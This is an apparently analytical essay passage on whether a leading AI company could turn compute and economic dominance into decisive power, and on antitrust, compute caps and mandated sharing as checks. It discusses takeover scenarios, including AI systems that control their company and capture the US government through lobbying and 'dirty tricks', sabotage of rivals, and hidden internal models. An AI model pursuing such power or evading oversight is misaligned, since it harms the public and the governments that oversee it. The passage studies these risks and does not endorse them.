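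Of the five firms, only Intel lost its lead mainly by failing at what it did best. That could also happen to an AI developer, since a company can have more compute than anyone else and still waste a year on a training method that doesn't work.

TSMC has led in the most advanced processes for only about eight years, less time than Ford dominated cheap cars. It has some advantages the others lacked, since it doesn't compete with its customers and can move from phone processors to AI chips as demand changes. But those customers would like another supplier, and most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a war could stop production.

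### The state's part

American governments acted against three of these firms, usually late. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil after its share of refining had been falling for three decades. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, when personal computers were already on sale. Government pressure may have helped competitors before these cases ended. A 1956 decree made IBM license its patents, and AT&T had to do the same that year. In 1969 IBM began to sell software separately from its machines, which created room for independent software companies. In Texas, the hostile legal climate helped keep Standard out of the oil field where its new competitors were growing.

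Governments have also created leading firms and rescued ones that fell behind. Taiwan's government backed TSMC when private investors were reluctant, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, partly to have a domestic alternative to TSMC. Firms trailing a leading AI developer could get similar help, especially if they are in another country.

### How far the comparison reaches

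These five firms are famous because reinvestment worked for them. Many others spent heavily and never became dominant. RCA, for example, built computers that could run much of the software for System/360, then left the business in 1971 after losing several hundred million dollars. A fair test of whether reinvestment leads to dominance would need to include firms like RCA. The five histories are more useful for studying what happens to a firm once it leads, though a different choice of firms might give a different picture there too.

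The leads also lasted for decades. Standard Oil still had most of American refining after 30 years, and IBM dominated computing for about 20. The leaders eventually declined, but too late to help any competitor that had already gone bankrupt.

AI can contribute more to its own improvement than the products in any of the five cases could. Kerosene and Model Ts did nothing to help design their successors. Engineers at IBM and Intel used computers to design new machines and chips, but people still did most of the thinking. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. An AI developer can also keep its best model to itself, whereas AMD's engineers could buy computers with Intel's best processors.

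## Could one company's economic lead become decisive?

Standard Oil dominated American refining, but it had to obey when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. An AI company could dominate its industry just as thoroughly without coming close to a decisive strategic advantage, which would take several more steps to reach.

| Step | Where the leading companies stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Earn more than any other AI developer | Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI |
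| Be the only company with frontier AI | OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level |
| Control most of the world's AI compute | OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% at the end of 2025 |
| Own more than half of the world's productive assets | Both rented nearly all of their chips |
| Control governments, or be able to ignore them | The US government could still force a model off the market |

The fourth step is by far the longest. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic equals only about 0.1% of world output.

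Tom Davidson examined the economic steps in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay is mostly about countries and ends with a shorter part on companies. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves out war.

### Why the largest economy might pull away

National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, as in the reinvestment equation when β is above 1. A country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

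Suppose one economy is 50% bigger than another and both grow by 3% a year. The smaller one needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the larger economy stays 14 years ahead, but its lead in size widens because 14 years brings more and more growth. Each row of the table assumes the doubling time stayed the same for the whole 14 years.

| Time for an economy to double | Larger economy as a multiple of the smaller | Larger economy's share of their combined output |
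|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5 | 60% |
| 7 years | 4 | 80% |
| 2 years | 128 | over 99% |

AI companies have leads of months, so growth would have to be far faster to open a gap this large. A company six months ahead would be 128 times its rival's size only if output had been doubling about every 26 days.

### What could hold the leader back

A country shares its growth with its trading partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another and not with the United States, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

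The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could also pass half alone, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI made American output eight times as large relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73% of the total. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at less than a tenth of world output, so it is weak evidence about whether a country can go from a quarter to three-quarters.

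No country can make everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. A country might accept that loss, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. But stopping trade could easily hurt the leader more than others, especially if it bought its best chips from Taiwan.

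Davidson finds the objection about copying most convincing. When an American company sells a robot abroad, it makes a profit, but the buyer can take the robot apart and learn from it. The company has little reason to care that the sale narrows its country's lead. AI companies would also want to work with foreign factories and workers, since most factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, leaving both the robots and the experience of making them in Germany.

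Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies forming a bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

The winning group could also split. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could keep the group together. A company under one management would probably stay together even more easily.

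A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader expanded into space, where far more energy is available; less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its advantage even after technology stopped improving and others had learnt everything it knew.

### One company against $400 trillion

In Davidson's company scenario, a firm automates AI research before anyone else and makes a burst of progress. It then buys most of the world's AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract investors or because its better algorithms get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. AI would eventually do far more mental work than people, so a monopoly on frontier AI would give the firm control of nearly all useful mental work.

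The firm would still need factories, machines and power stations to produce anything physical. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, or four times its annual output. No company could buy more than a small part of that, so the firm has to use what it owns to build more. He assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before it loses its edge in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with more than everyone else combined:

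$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Time for capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing new in the meantime, which becomes less realistic further down the table.

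Anthropic's existing commitments come to nearly as much as the starting sum, which makes that sum more plausible. But those commitments are mostly for compute, and data centres can't build more data centres by themselves.

Monthly doubling is the weakest step in the case for the company. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work. On a Forethought podcast, Damon Binder described a different method that gave a similar result. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how quickly an economy could copy itself if labour were free.

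Even annual doubling might take a while to begin, because only a small part of today's economy makes the machines that other industries need. A related calculation suggests that energy production couldn't double in the first two years after full automation, but could within about four. To double every month, the firm would probably need a new kind of manufacturing, such as nanotechnology in which tiny machines build almost any structure. Davidson and Hadshar expect this technology at a later stage.

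Davidson judged the scenario plausible but unlikely. The firm would have to establish a strong monopoly, quickly develop machines that copy themselves and avoid government intervention throughout. One advantage it would have over a country is that its managers could refuse any sale that helped others catch up.

He later raised his estimate of the odds. He had first considered how quickly capital would double immediately after AGI, but he came to think the relevant time was after a period in which AI rapidly improved its own software. By then the firm's AI would be much more capable and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

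In a discussion after the essay came out, Davidson suggested that the most plausible version might involve a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double in number monthly at first and then faster. He said he would still bet against it. Going from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes 10.6 doublings, so the firm would need one every 17 days on average to finish within six months.

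### Growing by trading with everyone else

Kokotajlo was more confident that a company could do this. He replied to Davidson that it could sell drugs, software, video games and consulting, then spend the income on raw materials and labour to build advanced robots and factories for its own use. It would keep its best AI to itself and sell the second best, which would still be far ahead of anything customers could get elsewhere. Once its robots could sustain and expand their own economy, the company would no longer need customers.

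Competitors could take the leader's products apart to copy them, but Kokotajlo expected this to take people months, by which time the designs would be obsolete. Davidson pointed out that the competitors would have AI too. If theirs were nearly as good, it could speed up copying as much as the leader's AI sped up invention. Kokotajlo agreed, but expected the leader to be the only one with superhuman AI for at least several months.

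Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much suppliers could demand. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the company in second place. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, hire its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson replied that this would take many months, because ASML built its factories from years of its suppliers' output and keeps some of its knowledge offline or in people's heads. He conceded that ASML would lose this bargaining power if the leader could stop anyone else from developing comparable AI, for example by sabotage.

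Even a modest payment to suppliers would matter because its effect compounds. If the company's capital could double every month but others took 20% of the new capital each time, the company would have $198 trillion after nine months, less than half of what the rest of the world started with. If others took 50%, it would have only $38 trillion. A tax on new factories would have the same effect, and some government could try to collect one wherever on Earth the company built.

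### Gaining influence over a government

A company that controlled a powerful government wouldn't need to own half of the world's factories. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he didn't think a company could. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo responded that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He thought a company might take over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, perhaps with some dirty tricks, rather than go to war with it. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of the company.

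He later gave Davidson an example of how this might begin. The leading company could urge the government to combine every developer's compute in one national project to beat China. The fine print would put that company's models and managers in charge. The company would then control chips that its rivals had refused to sell.

This route needs far less physical capital than Davidson's, but it needs AI that is much better than people at politics. We have no good way to estimate when such AI might arrive. Companies regularly win favourable rules by lobbying, but that takes much less power than controlling an army.

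Even a company that controlled the US government might not be able to dominate the world. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either of them because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that leaving this out of his essay was an oversight.

A large enough technological lead might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. In Kokotajlo's rough estimate, the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. Another podcast episode, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discusses the idea that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. But the world of 1910 had no nuclear weapons. A leader today would have to be sure of destroying or intercepting nearly all of an opponent's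 missiles.

### What governments can do to the company

The US government has already shown that it can take a leading developer's best models off the market. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The administration lifted the controls within weeks, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on 1 July (Mitchell, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

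Courts can limit this kind of power, though not reliably. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case, accepting that it needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). CCIA, a technology trade association, objected that the ruling widened what counts as a risk and left contractors uncertain (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*).

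The government could also become a part-owner. President Trump said in June that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*). At their latest valuations, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion and 5% of OpenAI about $63 billion. Stakes that small would give the government little control over either company, but a financial interest in the success of both.

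Some people, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), want full public ownership. Nationalisation would end a company's independence but not necessarily its lead. If the lead survived, it would belong to a state with an army. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo imagined that governments might nationalise some of the leading developers and give them almost unlimited funding.

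Automation could make a company easier to seize. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic today would need the researchers to keep working, and they could resign. If AI did nearly all the research, the government would mainly need the data centres, the model weights and the passwords. People still lead most of Anthropic's research. Automation would also leave fewer employees who knew what the company was doing and could warn others of trouble. And the company might have trained its AI to obey only its own managers.

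The argument that governments would stop such a company is weakest on timing. In Davidson's scenario, the company has $64 trillion of capital after six months, or about 14% of the new world total, and gains the other $448 trillion in the last three months. In the early months, officials might see the company mainly as a valuable military supplier and a large taxpayer, and worry that stopping it would help China. The company could grow eightfold during a three-month court case.

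A company can't hide trillions of dollars' worth of new mines and factories as easily as it can hide an AI model. Other governments would notice them, even if the company had already won over its own government.

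## Could antitrust law, compute caps or mandated sharing hold a leader back?

In June 2026 a single government order took Anthropic's two best models offline, but it did not give the company's rivals more customers, chips or knowledge. A government that wants to narrow a lead without shutting a company down can intervene at several points in the reinvestment loop.

| Part of the loop | Source of the leader's advantage | Possible remedy |
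|---|---|---|
| Models bring in revenue | Customers who can't easily switch | Antitrust cases, rules on switching and bundling |
| Money buys compute | Exclusive deals, or simply more money | Review of partnerships, caps on compute, shared access to compute |
| Compute produces better models | Larger training runs and more experiments | Limits on training runs |
| Discoveries stay in the company | Secret methods and models | Compulsory licensing, release of weights |

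### What antitrust law forbids

American law allows a company to become a monopoly by making a better product. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but the Supreme Court explained in 1966 that a company with monopoly power commits an offence only if it gained or kept that power through something other than a superior product, business skill or luck. A developer that spends its profits on chips, trains the best model and wins nearly every customer doesn't violate the Act, even if all its competitors go bankrupt.

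Antitrust law forbids some ways of shutting out competitors. Anthropic can order as many of Google's chips as it needs, but a court might object if Anthropic made Google promise not to supply OpenAI. Paying customers to refuse a rival's product can be illegal, as can forcing them to take one product to get another. Selling below cost can be illegal too, but the plaintiff has to show that the company is likely to recover its losses later, which is hard when prices keep falling. The Clayton Act also lets the government block the purchase of a company, or of shares in it, if the deal may substantially reduce competition.

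Antitrust law can therefore remove barriers that a leader puts in its rivals' way, but it can do little about a leader that simply reinvests more than they do.

### What regulators have done so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied the partnerships that helped pay for OpenAI's and Anthropic's early growth. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the two developers to provide information about their deals. The three cloud companies had invested a reported $24.3 billion in the two developers by then or soon afterwards.

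According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cloud companies that invested in AI developers received shares and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. FTC staff worried that a cloud company might favour its partner when compute was short, that developers would find it hard to change suppliers, and that cloud companies could use what they learnt about a partner's models and finances to build competing products. But the staff didn't assess whether any of this was illegal. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

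In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, not market power (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Its subpoenas asked for records of safety incidents (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named two cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for platforms that many businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper has harmed competition before the law's obligations apply. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the difficulty of switching as one reason for the decision and adds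 that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing the two companies' position.

Amazon has about 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) now requires Amazon and Microsoft to let customers move their data and switch between software services on their clouds, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue. Kirkwood noted that few of the law's other articles were written with cloud services in mind, and the European Commission is still investigating whether the law suits them. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has also signalled more AI investigations and possible rules to let customers use competing clouds side by side, according to *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (The News International, 2026).

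These obligations fall on OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers. If the rules make it easier to move between clouds, they could strengthen a leading developer by giving it more bargaining power when it buys compute. They would weaken it only if its sales depended on customers being stuck with one cloud.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. By March 2025 it had decided that none of the three qualified for a merger investigation. It later concluded that competition in cloud services was "not working well" and that Amazon and Microsoft should face further investigation (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (October 2026) would give Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would let the regulator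 impose special rules. The CMA is looking at bundling and at whether rivals can compete with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*).

The clearest antitrust intervention in the chip industry was against a merger. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The European Commission and the UK's CMA were also investigating the deal, and Nvidia dropped it two months after the FTC sued. None of the three agencies objected to Nvidia growing by selling better chips.

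### Three kinds of compute cap

A cap would limit the leader directly, whether or not it had treated its rivals unfairly. Most proposals concern single training runs and are meant to improve safety, not competition. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for governments to cap the compute anyone could use to train one system, and to lower the cap as training methods improved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a less strict rule under which developers would notify the government before any run above a threshold, such as 10²⁶ calculations. Later they might also need its approval, as they would for a rocket launch.

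A government could instead limit the total compute one company uses, or its share of the supply. American regulators similarly capped how much radio spectrum one mobile phone company could hold in an area between 1994 and 2003.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, one follower has 50, many small firms have 100 in total, and they all double their compute each year. If a cap stops the leader from buying some chips, other firms below the cap buy them.

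| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
| No training run above 50 units | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
| No company above 200 units | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| No company above 30% of the supply | 300 | 233 | 1.3 |

A limit on the size of training runs would not change the ratio of the leader's compute to its rivals', because the leader could use its other chips to run experiments or serve customers. Final training runs account for only a small part of R&D compute spending, so the limit would leave most of that spending unaffected. It could also protect a leader that had already trained a model above the limit, since nobody else could train one as large.

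A fixed limit on a company's total compute lets followers catch up, but it soon holds them back too. A limit on a company's share of compute rises automatically with supply, but the regulator has to know what the supply is. A company with 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have had 33% of the world's working compute by Epoch AI's lower estimate of supply and 25% by its higher one. Under a 30% cap, it would be breaking the law by the lower estimate but not by the higher one.

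### Measuring compute and getting round a cap

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording its owner in a registry. Auditors would check large data centres and receive anonymised reports on how much they were used. One method is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

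A compute cap couldn't assign chips to developers by ownership alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. If a regulator counted only the chips a developer rents directly, the developer could move more of its sales to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and use the freed chips for research. It could also license its model to a friendly company that stayed under its own limit. To close these gaps, the rules would have to count all compute used to train or run a developer's models, including compute that partners pay for.

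More efficient training methods weaken any limit on the compute used in training runs. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can do nine times as much with the same compute after two years. To hold capability steady, the government would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level over that period. Belfield acknowledges that thresholds would also work less well if developers could spread training across distant sites, or if scaling stopped improving models.

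An American cap could let a foreign company take the lead. A developer with an eighth of the permitted compute would reach the cap in three years if it doubled its chips annually. To prevent this, Belfield proposes an international agreement under which only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. He points out that one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Smuggling under the existing export controls suggests that enforcement would still be difficult.

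### When companies hold themselves back

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

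Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled whether two profit-seeking companies would slow down without being forced to. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the better of the two companies' models gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for ever. A company's profit depends on its own capability A and its rival's capability B:

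profit = e^(α·A − β·B)

Here α is greater than β, so both earn more if both improve equally. (This β has nothing to do with returns to scale.) With a constant risk λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, two level companies are both better off pacing than racing for ever if:

λ > (1 − g)·(α − β)

If α − β is 0.2 and safety advances at half the companies' top speed, pacing is better than racing when racing carries a disaster risk above about 10% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the threshold drops to 4%, because the companies give up less by waiting.

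Pacing also narrows a lead in this model. A leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower continues at full speed. But at intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

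If AI developers agreed to slow down, they might violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. They would probably need the government to require the slowdown or grant an exemption.

### Sharing compute, methods or weights

Mandated sharing leaves the leader free to grow but makes it give others some of what it has. The benefits and dangers depend on what it shares.

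| What the leader shares | What a follower gains | What it still lacks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips it couldn't buy or rent | The leader's methods | The leader has less compute for customers and research |
| Methods | Less time spent on experiments | Chips, and time to train a model | The leader may conceal the most valuable details |
| Weights | A finished model, immediately | The ability to build the next one | Nobody can take the model back |

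Shared compute helps small developers most. If a leader with 100 units gives 10 to a follower with 20, the compute ratio falls from 5 to 3. If the follower has 70, the ratio falls only from 1.4 to 1.1. A government could also provide compute itself. Marciniak recommends public research capacity so that universities can test companies' claims without depending on those companies for chips. But checking a frontier model takes far less compute than competing with one. At the data-centre prices given earlier, matching even OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost over $85 billion.

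Requiring the leader to license its methods would do little for a developer with too few chips to use them. It would help a large follower such as Google or Meta much more.

Requiring the leader to release its model's weights would help anyone who can run the model, but how much depends on the delay. Open-weight models are already only months behind the best closed ones, so release after a year would add little. Release after three months would help followers a great deal, but the leader would still be earning much of the model's revenue then, and the danger from misuse would be greatest.

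### The patents that AT&T had to give away

In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T had to let other firms use thousands of its patents for free. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. They bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which made over 90% of all American telephone equipment. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor.

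The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs, and the Secretary of Defense warned that separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Under the eventual settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties and stay out of other industries.

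In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They used Bell patents published before the lawsuit, so the case couldn't have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these to about 70,000 patents that had other owners but the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations.

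The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents began receiving more citations in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, and the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the study expired. Any cause of the increase other than free licensing would have had to appear and disappear at the same times.

| Effect of free licensing | Increase |
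|---|---|
| Citations from all other companies, first five years | 17% |
| Citations from start-ups and individual inventors | 32% |
| Citations from large, old companies | about 6% |
| Innovation in telephone equipment | none found |

The decree failed to open up the telephone equipment industry, which was its aim. A new manufacturer could use Bell's patents, but its most important potential customers were AT&T's own telephone companies, which bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In other industries, Bell owned useful technology but didn't control the customers. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with helping the American semiconductor industry get started.

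A later case did break up the Bell System. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by 19% after the 1984 break-up, because companies unrelated to Bell patented more. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. The break-up seems to have increased innovation in telecommunications, which free patents alone had not done.

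Patent citations are only a rough measure of innovation, and sharing would be harder to mandate for AI methods than it was for Bell's patents. Those patents were already public, and the decree removed royalties of 1–6% of the selling price. AI developers keep their best methods secret, so a government would first have to make them disclose those methods, then keep checking as the methods change. The results suggest that licensing would be most useful to companies applying AI in fields where the leader doesn't sell anything. In markets such as office software, where Google and Microsoft control both the AI assistant and the program people use it in, rivals would also need access to customers.

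Separating an AI lab from its parent's cloud or office software might provide that access. This wouldn't work for Anthropic, which rents its data centres and has no subsidiary like AT&T's Western Electric to sell. A government could split the developer itself, but each half would then have to pay for its own frontier research.

### Four objections

Antitrust cases move slowly compared with AI development. The first AT&T case lasted seven years, and seven years before 2026 OpenAI had only just announced GPT-2. The EU's cloud investigations began in November 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply, nearly 19 months later. During the investigations, OpenAI retook the top capability score from Google, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. A case can affect a company's behaviour before it ends, but even AT&T's early offer came five years after the government sued. Rules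 that apply in advance are faster once they exist. Acting early also worked better in Sytsma's simulations, though a regulator that acts on a lead of a few weeks will often restrain a company that was about to lose its lead anyway.

Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities. This risk is serious for weights, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Governments could require the leader to share methods, but only with developers that meet security standards, or to let rivals use a model on the leader's own computers. Both options are safer than public release but help fewer followers. A rule of this kind would also conflict with the defences against distillation that American agencies now recommend.

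A third worry is that companies will invest less if they have to share the results. AT&T's follow-on patenting fell after the decree, though by less than other companies' rose. Watzinger and colleagues think the fall was small mainly because regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment. AI developers have no such protection, so they might cut back more. But Goettler and Gordon's simulations of Intel and AMD suggest that some copying keeps followers competitive and makes the leader work harder. A short period of exclusive use before sharing, such as six months, would preserve part of the reward, but a leader can gain a lot in that time if AI is improving quickly.

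The last objection is that a state strong enough to break up private power may itself become too powerful. Belfield's scheme would let governments deny chips to companies that broke the rules, but a government could use the same power to punish a developer it disliked. A federal judge has already found one official action against Anthropic to be unlawful retaliation. Belfield also describes a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies that would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving AI to large technology companies or one state. Allies could restrain one another, but the project would still replace several competing developers with one. Licensing chips under published criteria, with a right of appeal, would be less risky than the joint project.

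The opposite danger is that a government comes to depend on the leader and protects it, as the Defense Department's support for AT&T suggests. A developer that supplied the best military AI would have a strong argument against any break-up.

### Matching the remedy to the lead

If a company leads because it has more money, and everyone already knows how to build the best models, forcing it to share its methods would achieve little. The useful remedies affect customers and compute: bans on exclusive contracts, easier switching, equal access to cloud capacity and, in an extreme case, a cap on one company's share of compute. There may also be enough time to use them, since in the earlier worked example with β = 1, the company that reinvested more took three years to build 2.5 times its rival's compute.

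A lead built on automated research would be harder to deal with. An internal model has no customers for antitrust law to protect, and using it to do better research isn't an antitrust offence. A regulator might not know the model existed, so companies would first have to report what their internal models could do and how much research they were doing.

A cap on total compute might become more effective as research becomes automated. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, halving a company's compute slows its progress by about 27% if people do the research. If AI does all the research on the same chips, halving the compute also halves the labour, and progress slows by 50%. But the AI would also be working on more efficient methods, which could make up some of the loss.

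Mandated sharing targets this kind of lead more directly. A government could require the leader to sell its rivals access to any model it uses for its own research, without handing over the weights. Rivals with plenty of chips could then speed up their research too. The leader's time lead would probably shrink, but more companies would be racing to build better AI with AI, and safety research would have less time to keep up.
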